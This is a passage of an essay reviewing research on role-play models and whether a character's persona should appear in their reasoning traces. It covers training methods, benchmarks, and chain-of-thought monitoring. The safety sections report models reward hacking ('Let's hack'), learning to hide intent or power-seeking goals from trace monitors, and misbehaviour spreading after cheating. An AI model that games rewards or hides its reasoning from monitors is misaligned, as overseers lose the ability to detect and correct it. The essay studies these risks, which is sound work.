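Their system, HER, first writes a hidden plan in the third person. The character's thoughts then appear in the reply, mixed with actions and speech. In one example, Elizabeth Bennet from *Pride and Prejudice* meets Mr Darcy at Pemberley. The hidden plan is to stay polite and "deflect with irony". In the visible reply, she wonders why he is looking at her, raises an eyebrow and calls the grounds "unexpectedly pleasant".

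In HER, the narrator rather than the character therefore plans the reply in the reasoning trace, and the character's thoughts are part of the final answer. This means HER is not clear evidence that a persona can be carried into the trace. But the model writes Elizabeth's thought before her spoken line, so the thought can influence that line just as a trace can influence an answer.

Novels contain a lot of dialogue but seldom give the full reasoning behind each line, so Du and colleagues had a language model reconstruct it. The model first wrote thoughts that would explain what a character said or did next. It then drafted a third-person plan from the story so far and revised it after seeing the true continuation, so that the plan wouldn't lead to actions the character never took. Finally, it compared the character's profile with the novel, added facts that the new reasoning relied on and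 removed unsupported details. The equivalent for Varga would be to add a particular failed replication to her profile because one of her reconstructed thoughts mentions it.

This procedure ties the reasoning to the profile, but it works backwards from a known action. Du and colleagues acknowledge that several motives could explain the same line. The model learns to give plausible reasons for what a character did, which may not be the reasons the novelist had in mind.

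After training the model on these examples, Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a second model as judge. To build the judge, they had a language model derive criteria from 300,000 simulated comparisons between responses, and experts helped reduce these criteria to 51 principles. For each new scene, the judge writes suitable criteria, uses each one to compare a response from the model in training with one from a frozen earlier version, and picks a winner. The model in training receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The judge never sees the hidden plan, so the plan affects the reward only through the reply that follows it.

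Du and colleagues tested HER on CoSER, a benchmark built from scenes in novels, using 200 conversations of 20 rounds each. Another language model scored the replies by deducting points from 100. The starting model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 22.86. The average rose to 48.64 after fine-tuning without the hidden plan, to 50.92 with the plan added, and to 53.12 after reinforcement learning. The total gain is 30.26 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as a percentage.

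Most of that gain came from fine-tuning on good role-play. The hidden plan added 2.28 points. Its largest effect was on character fidelity, a measure of how closely the replies keep to the character, which rose by 3.21 points. The plan that made the replies more faithful was written in the third person, so the result fits the view that reasoning should stay outside the character at least as well as it fits the view that the persona can be carried into the reasoning.

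### Grading the trace

HER's training leaves the hidden plan ungraded. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, went further and graded the trace too. Their format for it, Psy-CoT, has three steps:

1. *Interaction perception* covers the scene and what the other person says, feels and intends. The student asking Varga about the project may be hoping for permission to continue.
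2. *Psychological empathy* works out how the character's background and values produce an emotional reaction, and how much of it the character would show. Varga has seen results like these before and won't hide her doubts.
3. *Logical construction* sets a short-term goal that the character would naturally pursue, even an impulsive or unwise one. Varga wants to prevent a fourth study.

The last step of Psy-CoT is the clearest attempt in this literature to carry the character's judgment into the chain of thought. An ordinary reasoning model looks for the best advice, but here the model is meant to work out what the character would try to do, including the mistakes she would make.

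Used only as a prompt, Psy-CoT raised Llama 3.3 70B's scores by 5.2% on CoSER and 4.2% on CharacterBench. But it lowered Qwen2.5 14B's CharacterBench score from 3.77 to 3.68, and models of around 7 billion parameters couldn't follow its steps reliably.

Xu and colleagues therefore turned to reinforcement learning. A language model graded each trace on the three steps and on whether the answer followed from it, and graded the answer separately. Critics of rewarding traces think it harms safety monitoring. Xu and colleagues ran into another problem: grades rose even though their models kept producing stock gestures and phrases that would suit almost any character.

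They trace this to how the standard algorithm assigns credit. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if Varga's reply earns a high grade, a stock sigh gets as much credit as her remark about the shrinking effect. Their alternative, RAPO, gives more credit to tokens that depend on the profile.

To find those tokens, RAPO runs the model twice over the same text, once with the profile and once without it. At each position t, it compares how uncertain the model is about the next token:

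$$s_t = H(p_t^{-}) - H(p_t^{+})$$

Here p⁻ and p⁺ are the model's next-token distributions without and with the profile, respectively. H is entropy, the average of log(1/p) over the possible next tokens, weighted by each token's probability p. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Suppose that only two words are possible at each of three points in the reply to the student. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

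| Choice of next word | Without profile | With profile | s_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| "suspicious" or "encouraging" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 |
| "Sorry" or "How" as an opening | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.368 |
| "continue" or "stop" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.325 − 0.325 = 0 |

In the first row, Varga's profile settles an open choice, so uncertainty falls and s_t is positive. In the second row, the model without a profile almost always opens with sympathy. Varga might well skip that and ask how many people were in the first study, so her profile makes the opening less predictable and s_t is negative. The profile matters equally in both places. The sign of s_t shows whether the profile narrowed or widened the choice, and its size shows how much the model's uncertainty changed. If RAPO credited only positive values, it would give no credit wherever a profile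 leads the model away from a stock phrase.

RAPO ignores sizes below 0.1. For larger ones, it increases a token's weight by up to 20% when the response earned an above-average grade and reduces it by up to 10% when the grade was below average. The tokens in the first two rows would reach these limits. The reduction keeps the model from abandoning Varga's way of talking when a reply fails for some other reason.

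In the third row, Varga's profile reverses the advice but leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so s_t is zero and RAPO treats the word as if the profile had no bearing on it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss shifts that leave entropy unchanged. Those may be the most important shifts for anyone who wants a particular person's judgment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that compares the two distributions directly, would catch this one. It is 1.76 in the third row.

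Xu and colleagues trained three small models with Psy-CoT and tested them on CoSER. The character fidelity column for GRPO gives the results of the same training without the extra weighting.

| Model | Average, before | Average, RAPO | Character fidelity, before | Character fidelity, GRPO | Character fidelity, RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.11 | 47.87 | 35.72 | 34.64 | 39.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.31 | 47.74 | 37.42 | 34.45 | 37.50 |
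| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.69 | 44.55 | 30.22 | 35.08 | 33.99 |

The averages rose clearly, but character fidelity did not always rise with them. For Qwen2.5, fidelity barely changed, while the score for anthropomorphism, or how human the character seems, rose from 33.15 to 44.67. GRPO raised the averages of both Qwen models but lowered their character fidelity. For Llama, GRPO produced better fidelity than RAPO did. So a model can learn to write psychologically detailed traces and seem more human without portraying the character in the profile more faithfully.

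Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on CoSER's own training dialogues scored much higher on fidelity, at 45.17, without Psy-CoT. But it did slightly worse on CharacterBench than the model without fine-tuning, so some of its advantage probably came from familiarity with the CoSER benchmark.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 with RAPO but without the trace. This version scored 44.65 on CoSER, compared with 47.74 with the trace, and the two versions scored almost the same on CharacterBench (3.73 and 3.75). The trace helped, but about half of the improvement on CoSER occurred without it.

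Other methods use different rewards. *CogDual* (2025) uses rule-based rewards to train a trace with fixed fields for the surroundings, other people's behaviour, emotions and intentions, and the character's own memories and feelings. According to *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Character-R1 rewards a trace for stating and explaining what the character is attending to, and rewards an answer for overlapping with a reference reply. CRPO, which has the same lead authors as Role-Aware Reasoning, adds separate scores for task and style. It grades a response's logic against others in its group but its style against the character's running average, because otherwise the best response in a group would earn a positive advantage even if every response had lost the character. CRPO also adds a response written without the profile to each group as an example of what to avoid.

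CRPO's separation of task and style partly fits the view that a persona reaches only the answer. It assumes that the logic of a good response can be graded without reference to the character, who determines only the style. Varga's logic and style are harder to separate, because her suspicion of three barely significant results is part of how she solves the problem. A grader that scores only logic might mark her down for it.

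### A persona that nobody assigned

All these researchers were trying to put characters into reasoning traces. OpenAI found in 2025 that training can also do this unintentionally. When the company rewarded o3-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, for giving bad advice, the model began to name other personas in its traces.

This finding fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which a language model writes characters and training selects among them. Bad advice is out of character for a helpful assistant, so a model that has to produce it may do best by drawing on another character who would give it. If that is right, the required content of the answers can bring a persona into the trace, even without examples of in-character thinking. Rewarding a model for Varga's conclusions might then change its reasoning too, though nobody appears to have tried this with an ordinary profile.

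A model that says which character it is playing, and then works out what that character would say, is still narrating the character rather than thinking as it. But the traces show at least that a model does not always reason as the default assistant, even when it comes from a company whose models' traces usually read like a detached plan.

### Traces that merely sound in character

Most of the evidence for this view depends on language models as judges, and a judge may reward a trace or a reply for sounding like the character. Varga's "Oh, not another shrinking effect" trace sounds like her but makes the default assistant's argument. It could still score well on the role relevance scale that Tang and colleagues used, because a judge would notice its impatience more easily than its lack of suspicion.

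The researchers' own results partly support the objection. Xu and colleagues found that grades rose while stock phrases persisted. Du and colleagues found that a judge trained on unbalanced examples took a shortcut, and by the end of training it picked the same response as better on every criterion in 93.8% of comparisons. Balanced examples reduced this to 28.7%, but the judge's accuracy on 800 test pairs was still only 74%.

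An example from Tang and colleagues shows the same difficulty. They asked several models to play the owner of a bun shop, a harsh and arrogant man who cares about profit. The model trained with Role-Aware Reasoning insulted and threatened an employee, and Tang and colleagues rated its reply above the others for its intensity. But the models trained on ordinary traces had also expressed much the same profit motive, so the visible improvement was in how the owner talked.

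Better judges can answer part of the objection. Du and colleagues compared their judge's choices with those of human experts on 4,739 pairs of responses. The judge agreed with the experts 60% of the time when it used a fixed list of principles. Criteria written for the particular scene raised agreement to 86%, and comparing the responses side by side, with written analysis, raised it to 93%. A criterion for Varga's scene could be whether she noticed that the effect halves each time the sample quadruples, and bluntness alone would not satisfy it.

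Xu and colleagues also asked five doctoral candidates to compare conversations. The candidates preferred RAPO to the untrained models in 70% of comparisons and to the other training methods in 55 to 60%, so the gains are probably not just a quirk of the automatic judge. However, the candidates gave an overall impression based on the same four criteria used to reward answers in training, and people, like models, can mistake a convincing voice for convincing thought.

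It is harder for a model to score well on multiple-choice tests through voice alone. On one such test, SocialBench, Role-Aware Reasoning averaged 65.4, compared with 61.1 for plain distillation. Much of the gain came from questions about how a character behaves in a group. The score for one category, negative social preferences, rose from 45.5 to 68.5, which is some of the best evidence that the training changed more than style. However, the score for understanding a situation fell from 43.8 to 35.2.

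Another approach is to decide in advance what the character should be thinking. In addition to passages from novelists, *Guess What I am Thinking* uses references based on what literary experts and fan communities have written about characters' thoughts in particular scenes. A trace with a character's temper but the wrong motive would not match these references. However, they exist mainly for well-known fiction, which may be in a model's training data. A user who has just written Varga's profile has no similar references for checking Varga's thoughts.

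## The view that the reasoning should stay outside the character

Some people would keep Varga out of the trace even if a model could think as her perfectly well, for two reasons. The first is that a writer can work out what she would say without thinking as her. The second is safety, because developers read traces to see what a model is doing, and they may find out less from a trace if the model has learned to write it in someone's voice.

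### What a novelist can work out from outside

A novelist can decide that a character will refuse an inheritance while thinking mostly about the plot, and a biographer can predict how a dead subject would have voted without sharing the subject's politics. Du and colleagues relied on the same ability when they gave HER a third-person plan. Anthropic's description of language models as "actors or authors" fits both sides of the dispute, since an actor may try to feel a character's anger while an author only has to write it convincingly.

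Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how people predict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) sets out the two main accounts. In the "theory" account, people infer others' decisions from a largely unconscious stock of psychological principles, such as that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. In the "simulation" account, people imagine having the other person's beliefs and goals, use their own decision-making to reach a decision, and attribute that decision to the other person. Similarly, an engineer can predict how an aeroplane will behave by calculating from aerodynamics or by testing a model of it.

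Narrator reasoning resembles theory, and in-character reasoning resembles simulation. Theory should fail when its principles don't cover the case. According to her profile, Varga trusts large samples, which is enough to predict that she would be suspicious of these three results but not what she would notice about them. The risk in simulation is that the simulator mistakes its own thoughts for the character's. People often assume that others know what they know, and a model playing Varga in 1950 could likewise assume that she knows about preregistration. The philosopher Jane Heal adds that simulation works only for changes of mind that involve reasoning. Imagining someone's beliefs won't show what a drug would do to them, and it probably won't show how Varga treats students after a sleepless night.

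Daniel Dennett doubted that the two accounts really differ. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in the wind, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why imagining someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that two people, unlike a person and a bridge, are similar enough for one to run the other's reasoning. It is unclear whether this reply applies to a language model, because although the model learned from human writing, we don't know how closely its processing resembles Varga's. If the resemblance is weak, an in-character trace may just be a theory of Varga written in the first person, with no advantage over a narrator's.

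In Goldman's account, a simulation ends with a judgment about the other person, such as "Varga would suspect there was never an effect", so a narrator's sentence could also report the result of a simulation that took place inside the network. Many philosophers now think that people combine the two methods, and a model might too.

This favours the first argument, at least in principle, because a narrator can write out every step of Varga's thinking about the three studies. In practice, the narrator may rely only on her profile to predict that she would be suspicious, without examining the numbers as she would.

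### What a rewarded trace stops showing

The second argument starts from how useful traces have been to developers. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models often stated their intentions openly, even writing "Let's hack" before subverting a task, and that a second model could flag such passages. The company also warned that strong supervision of the trace could teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving. Its paper *CoT Monitoring* concluded that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the gains from training traces directly.

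OpenAI has kept to this position in its later statements. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring reasoning traces could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers, but may be fragile to changes in training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such monitoring an important part of the company's safety strategy. Korbak and colleagues see it as one layer of protection alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

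Rewarding a model for how its trace looks can make the trace stop reflecting the computation behind the answer. Suppose a model playing Varga tells the student to continue because the student plainly hopes to hear that. Without such a reward, the trace might include this reason. A grader looking for Varga's manner would mark it down, since she does not soften bad news. The model could earn a better grade by changing its advice, or by keeping the advice and leaving the student's hopes out of the trace. The student's message would still be in the prompt, so it could still influence the answer. In the second case, a reader would see three sceptical sentences in Varga's voice, then a surprisingly kind verdict with no reason given.

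A reward should do more damage when it conflicts with what the model needs to write. In one experiment, researchers penalised long traces while a model tracked a series of coin flips, and the model began using abbreviations that made its working unclear. A reward for sounding like Varga would create little conflict if the answer's grader also rewarded her real opinion, but more if it rewarded satisfying the student.

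Grading only the answer does not fully protect the trace either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which pressure on answers can reach it. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise the habit to its traces. Second, the trace comes before the answer and influences it. With a reward R that depends only on the answer, the basic reinforcement learning update follows

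$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y_{ans})\,\big(\nabla \log p(y_{CoT} \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y_{ans} \mid x, y_{CoT})\big)\Big]$$

where ∇ gives the direction in which training adjusts the model. The reward also multiplies the first term in the inner brackets, which belongs to the trace. If safe-looking traces tend to precede safe-looking answers, training makes those traces more common, though no grader has read them.

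Developers have also graded traces by mistake. Anthropic exposed traces in 8% of episodes for three of its models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's report on a similar mistake. The affected graders scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear effect on the grades or on its measure of monitorability, and Redwood Research judged that this removed about 80% of the extra concern.

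The remaining concern was about rare events. Redwood Research put the chance that the models had learned to stop mentioning things like power-seeking goals at roughly 3%. In its hypothetical case, a model mentions such goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower grade each time. That comes to 15 episodes in a million (the review prints a figure ten times higher). OpenAI's tests could miss an effect this rare, but a large enough training run might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goals. Rewarding a trace for sounding like a character would be a much heavier intervention because it would put pressure on the trace in every role-play episode. Even light training can change how models write their traces. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that training on 240 examples raised four models' average compliance with new kinds of instructions about their traces from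 2.9% to 8.8%.

Some of the loss may be reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train models to increase the mutual information between trace and answer. For a given prompt, this quantity is

$$I(y_{CoT};\, y_{ans} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y_{ans} \mid x, y_{CoT})}{p(y_{ans} \mid x)}\right]$$

This quantity is zero if changing the trace would not change the probabilities of the model's answers. In three models with deliberately degraded traces, the method recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose traces had not been degraded.

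A developer could therefore train a trace to sound like Varga and then try to restore its connection to the answer. But high mutual information between the trace and the answer does not guarantee an honest explanation. It would be high for a model that began its trace with "Right" whenever it was going to answer "stop" and "Oh" whenever it was going to answer "continue", even if the trace gave no reasons.

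Even untrained traces are not fully transparent. Anthropic cautioned in 2025 that models very often base decisions on factors they do not mention in their thinking, so monitoring could not support strong claims about safety. Incomplete traces can still be useful and easy to spoil, which is the argument for leaving them alone.

### Whether training teaches a motive or a prediction

The reply to nostalgebraist that relayed OpenAI's view of the detached planner also makes a case against it. Suppose a model refuses to help with a fraud. In its trace, it might write "this would ruin someone, and I don't want any part in it" or "the assistant should decline, since the guidelines count this as harm". Both lead to the same refusal and the same reward. But training on the first strengthens the character's own motive for refusing, while training on the second strengthens the model's skill at predicting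 what good behaviour looks like. A character with its own motives might hold up better in situations that the guidelines don't cover.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" mostly to mean high-level features inside the network that help it simulate personas, and does not claim that models feel desires. These features affect behaviour across many situations and describe the writer of a text more than the situation. If training strengthens the features that produced a rewarded text, it could change the model's behaviour well beyond the training cases.

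Some evidence supports this kind of spread. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 to name birds by their outdated 19th-century names, it also began to express 19th-century opinions about men and women. An Anthropic experiment bears more directly on the argument about motives. Models learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, and then behaved worse in unrelated tests. Telling them beforehand not to cheat made the wider misbehaviour nearly 50% worse, whereas the prompts that most encouraged cheating reduced it by around 70% or more. The effect seems to have depended on what the cheating meant in context as well as on the cheating itself. Anthropic varied the instructions, however, and did not compare traces written by a character with traces written by a planner.

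The reply calls the argument "handwavy" and does not recommend that companies act on it. It also describes a planner that users can't steer as a reasonable tradeoff for readable traces. The point is partly a prediction that a company that cares more about a consistent character than about monitoring will have a reason to train its traces.

The writer had two replies to OpenAI's point that its models' character is already fairly robust. The first was that Claude's character seems more robust than that of OpenAI's models. Anthropic may simply be better at character training, but Claude's more Assistant-like traces may also have contributed. This is weak evidence, since the two companies' models differ in many other ways. The second reply was that future models will need much more robust characters than today's, and the planner may not be good enough for them. That is hard to test in advance.

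Developers could try to avoid the conflict by training the character only in the answers and hoping that it spreads to the traces. The writer doubts this would work, because OpenAI's models show little of their trained character in their traces. Even if the character did take over the trace completely, the trace would have changed as much as if someone had trained it directly, with much the same risk to monitoring.

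*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* describes an experiment in which a character did spread. It follows up a suggestion by the writer Fiora that Claude 3 Opus became unusually well-behaved partly because it kept explaining its good motives, so training rewarded those motives as well as the behavior. The experimenter gave GPT-4.1 a list of 15 character traits, including a deep love of humanity, and had it reason about them before answering. The experimenter then fine-tuned the model on 350 examples to prefer those answers to its ordinary ones, without training it on the reasoning.

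The experimenter next gave GPT-4.1 a hidden scratchpad and put it in a scenario where its developer wanted it to comply with harmful requests. A classifier found that the model explained its own good motives, unprompted, in 100% of the scratchpads. But GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so it had no established reasoning style for the new character to displace. OpenAI's reasoning models do have one, which may be why their character appears in their answers but not in their reasoning.

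The scratchpads were also melodramatic. One called a request for help with cheating on a test "a moment of extreme moral gravity". Fiora replied that such explanations only help if they read as sincere, and predicted that rewarding a show of virtue would produce good behaviour that "generalizes like a mask". Training on Varga's "Oh, not another shrinking effect" trace would have a similar problem, because it would strengthen her impatience without affecting her suspicion of the data.

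### From a permanent character to a borrowed one

The transparency argument and the argument about motives were mainly about the default assistant, a character that developers want a model to keep. Pasting Varga's profile into a chat doesn't train the model, so it doesn't strengthen her motives or make the model's traces less useful in other conversations.

A prompted persona can still confuse a monitor. If a model playing a poisoner writes "I'll wait until he has finished his wine", the monitor has to decide whether the plan belongs to the character or to the model. "The poisoner would wait" is much easier to classify. This is a reason to prefer a narrator even when no training is involved, though a company could also reduce the confusion by telling the monitor about the role.

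Training a model to play many characters again reduces transparency, since graders would be shaping its traces. The argument about motives applies less well here. RoleBench's 95 characters want different things, and their in-character traces share a readiness to adopt whatever motives the profile supplies, which is closer to an actor's skill than to any one character's values. Some of the characters will also be villains, whose motives a developer would not want to strengthen.

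The argument about motives applies best to a model trained to emulate one real person, although the aim is then to match that person's judgment rather than to behave well. OpenAI's reply is weaker here, because a model can imitate someone robustly and still be consistently wrong about what they would decide. Suppose that Varga were real and a developer rewarded a model for matching her past advice. If most of the students she advised had brought her effects that shrank as the samples grew, a planner could do well by learning that she usually says "stop". A model that reasoned from her suspicion of small samples would match the same advice, but it would be more likely to get the next case right, when a student brings three studies whose effect stays the same size as the samples grow.

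## Does reasoning first make role-play more or less faithful?

The three views imply different effects when a model reasons before it speaks as a character. If the trace is assistant reasoning, it should do little to improve the portrayal and may make it worse. If a model can think as Varga, or plan her lines as a novelist would, reasoning first should help. Researchers can begin to test this without reading any traces, by having models play the same characters with and without reasoning and scoring the replies.

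### Six benchmarks and 24 models

Feng, Dou and Kong reported a large test of this kind in February 2025, in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*. Seventeen ordinary chat models, ranging from very small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, answered directly, then again with a prompt to reason step by step. The third condition used seven reasoning models: o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and four "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller existing models to imitate R1's responses.

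The step-by-step prompt tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | With step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Choose a character's motive from several options | Accuracy | Lower |
| SocialBench | Answer multiple-choice questions about a role and recall earlier dialogue | Accuracy and matching of key points | Lower |
| HPD | Reply as Harry Potter | Word overlap with a reference reply | Lower |
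| CharacterEval | Reply as one of 77 characters, in Chinese | A model trained on human annotations | Lower |
| RoleBench | Answer general and role-specific questions | Word overlap with a reference reply | Higher |
| InCharacter | Answer personality questionnaires in character | A language model interprets the answers | Higher |

These effects differ greatly in strength. On CroSS-MR, 16 of the 17 models did worse with the prompt, and average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 42.8%. On HPD and CharacterEval, only 10 of the 17 did worse, which is close to the half expected by chance.

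The gains are also unreliable. InCharacter has only 32 test characters, and with reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.48 to 0.75 on one English questionnaire but fell from 0.50 to 0.40 on the other. One of the largest gains on RoleBench is almost certainly an error. Qwen2.5 72B's score rises from 3.21 when it answers directly to 23.61 with reasoning, but 3.21 is also the CharacterEval score printed for it in the row above.

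Feng and colleagues also concluded that reasoning models are poorly suited to role-play and that distilled models do worse than their originals. On CroSS-MR, all four distilled models scored 11 to 13 points lower than ordinary chat models of the same family and size. But the distilled Llama 70B beat its original on SocialBench, averaging 89.5 against 85.8. Distillation also retrains a model on another model's responses, so a distilled model differs from its original in more than whether it reasons first.

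Distilled models may also be a poor guide to reasoning models in general. *PersonaEval* (2025), which tests whether models can identify who is speaking in a dialogue, found that a model distilled from R1 barely improved on the model it was built on, while QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, improved a great deal. But in tests by Feng and colleagues, an earlier version of QwQ scored about the same as the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B at recognising motives (62.0% and 61.8%).

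Some of the lowest scores look like measurement failures. On English questions about a role's knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 83.1% to 46.1% when it reasoned step by step. R1 scored 47.2% and o1-mini 44.2%, yet an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 85.8%. Such a small model is unlikely to know the roles so much better than R1 does. The scoring software may have failed to find the chosen option in some models' longer responses, in which case those scores don't measure how well the models played the role.

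### Attention diversion and style drift

To find out why reasoning hurt, Feng and colleagues sampled 300 cases, 50 from each benchmark, in which Qwen2.5 7B had done worse with the step-by-step prompt. They drew two explanations from these cases, attention diversion and style drift, which Tang and colleagues later took up.

Both explanations are plausible, but this method could not establish either as the cause. Feng and colleagues do not report how often each problem occurred, and they did not look for the same problems in cases where reasoning had helped. If the model also wrote stiffly in those cases, stiffness would not explain the failures.

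Style drift also fits the benchmark results poorly. The clearest fall was on CroSS-MR, a multiple-choice test that doesn't grade the style of the reply. On RoleBench, formal prose should lower scores by reducing the overlap with a reply written for the role, but reasoning mostly raised them. Attention diversion fits the CroSS-MR result better, since a model that loses track of a character's profile could easily pick the wrong motive.

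Word overlap is a crude measure of fidelity. If the reference reply for Varga were "Stop now and publish what you have", then "I wouldn't run a fourth study" would be just as much like her but share almost no words with the reference.

The study includes little about the reasoning traces. In its main example, someone tells the pirate Jack Sparrow that his boat has been stolen. GPT-4 Turbo, replying without reasoning first, says the boat is "temporarily misplaced". After reasoning, it has Sparrow announce that he will steal her back. Feng and colleagues prefer the first reply, which is funnier, but they omit the reasoning behind the second, so a reader can't tell whether the model wrote that trace as Sparrow scheming or as an assistant listing his traits.

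A lower score also would not settle whether the persona reached the reasoning. A trace could be in character throughout and still get the character's motives wrong, and a plain list of profile facts in the assistant's voice could improve a reply. So the study mainly bears on whether generic reasoning helps role-play.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring attention diversion in *When Thinking Fails*, though they tested ordinary instructions instead of characters. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that software can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. A step-by-step prompt lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models. In Llama 3 8B, the share of rules followed fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

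Li and colleagues then measured attention, the weight a model places on each part of the earlier text. While writing the answer, models that had reasoned first gave less attention to the words stating the rules. This may be partly because attention weights add up to one, so a long reasoning trace leaves less for everything else. A persona profile at the top of a prompt would also have to share attention with the trace.

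The effect was much smaller in models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without thinking and 90.2% with it, and R1 scored 83.3% against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training. Most of the models Feng and colleagues tested also lacked this training and reasoned only because a prompt told them to.

### A trace that sounds like a kindergartener

In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning traces. They told three small reasoning models to play a kindergartener, a school pupil at one of three levels, a college student or a university teacher. The models answered 1,568 exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, the exams that British pupils take at about 18. A model playing a kindergartener faithfully should fail nearly all of them.

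Another language model scored each trace from 0 to 2 for how well its language and tone suited the role. With a prompt that only named the role, the traces averaged between 1.22 and 1.50. The models still correctly answered 81 to 90% of the questions above their role's level, and their overall accuracy was almost the same whichever role they had.

The voice scores varied widely between roles, and some were probably easy to get, since a university teacher sounds a lot like the default assistant. The judge also did not distinguish traces where the model reasons as a child from traces where it plans a child's reply. Still, a one-line prompt affected how these traces sounded, though the knowledge behind them stayed the model's own. This counts against a strict version of the view that the persona reaches only the answer.

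Stronger instructions helped some models stay in role. When Sarapat and colleagues told the models to answer "idk" to anything beyond the role's ability, accuracy on questions above the role's level fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 90% to 43% for Qwen3.5 4B. OLMo 3 7B hardly changed until the researchers wrote the opening of its response. Its accuracy on questions above the role's level then fell to 25%, but its accuracy on questions that suited the role also fell, from 88% to 51%.

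Sarapat and colleagues did not run the same models with thinking off, so reasoning may not be the cause of the excess knowledge. Their result matters most for personas defined by what they don't know. For example, if Varga were placed in 1950, she might grumble convincingly in her trace but still design the study as a statistician would today.

### Recovering a thought from a novel

*Guess What I am Thinking* tests in-character thinking more directly, by asking for a thought that an author has already written down. Its benchmark, ROLETHINK, draws on the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the gold set contains 405 thoughts from 22 characters. In one scene, Queen Cersei asks Ned Stark whether he loves his children. In the missing thought, he wonders what he would do if another child threatened his own children's lives, and hopes that he never finds out.

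The silver set has 211 scenes in which the novel does not give the character's thoughts, so it uses analyses by fans and literary experts as the reference. Human raters scored how much of the reference each model's version covered, from 1 to 5. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| What the model had to work with | Gold set | Silver set |
|---|---|---|
| The character's name and a short introduction | 1.9–2.5 | 3.1–3.7 |
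| The same, plus three retrieved passages | 2.1–2.7 | 3.3–3.9 |
| All the character's earlier chapters | 2.7–2.9 | 3.5–4.1 |
| MIRROR | 2.7–3.2 | 3.9–4.4 |

MIRROR, the researchers' own method, has the model recall related events, retrieve passages about them, predict how other people would react, and then condense the results into a thought. Retrieval mattered most, and without it the best gold score fell from 3.2 to 2.4.

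Models trained to reason had little advantage. R1 and GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, both scored 2.4 on the gold set with a short introduction and 3.0 with MIRROR. Knowing story events, such as what had happened to Ned Stark, helped more than being good at reasoning. The silver scores are higher partly because a plausible motive is easier to produce than the particular thought an author chose.

Three literary experts who read a sample of the generated thoughts found them more logical than the references but emotionally simpler, and better at anger and fear than at conflicted loyalty or suppressed guilt. The models kept the characters' voice and vocabulary, so style drift is not inevitable when a model writes out a character's reasoning. However, these models were mostly writing thoughts on request, not thinking that way unprompted.

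The researchers also had models write a character's thoughts before taking other role-play tests, including CroSS-MR, where the generic prompt had lowered scores so much. Claude 3.5 scored 65.9% with no thoughts, 69.0% after writing thoughts from a short introduction, and 72.2% with MIRROR. Taken at face value, these results mean that reasoning about the character can improve performance even on a test where general reasoning lowers it.

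Claude 3.5 scored 64.9% without MIRROR's retrieval step, slightly below its score with no thoughts, so much of MIRROR's benefit may come from extra information about the character. The gains also agree more closely than separate measurements of five models normally would. Writing thoughts added between 3.10 and 3.15 points on CroSS-MR for every model tested, and retrieved passages then added exactly 1.60 points for each. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

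*R-CHAR* (2025) has similar results on SocialBench, where the generic prompt also lowered scores. Its method guides the model's thinking towards the role, and short thinking worked at least as well as elaborate chains. The score for understanding long contexts rose from 34.6% to 68.6%.

### Villains, with thinking on and off

When a comparison uses different models or different prompts, something other than reasoning may explain the result. Many newer models have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off, so the same model can be compared with and without it.

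Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, made this comparison while studying how well models play bad people. They sorted characters from novels into four moral levels and tested 200 from each:

1. moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*
2. flawed but good characters
3. egoists, who put their own interests first
4. villains, such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon

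The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a profile and a scene. A judge model then listed everything in the performance that did not fit the character and rated each lapse from 1 to 5 for severity. The fidelity score was

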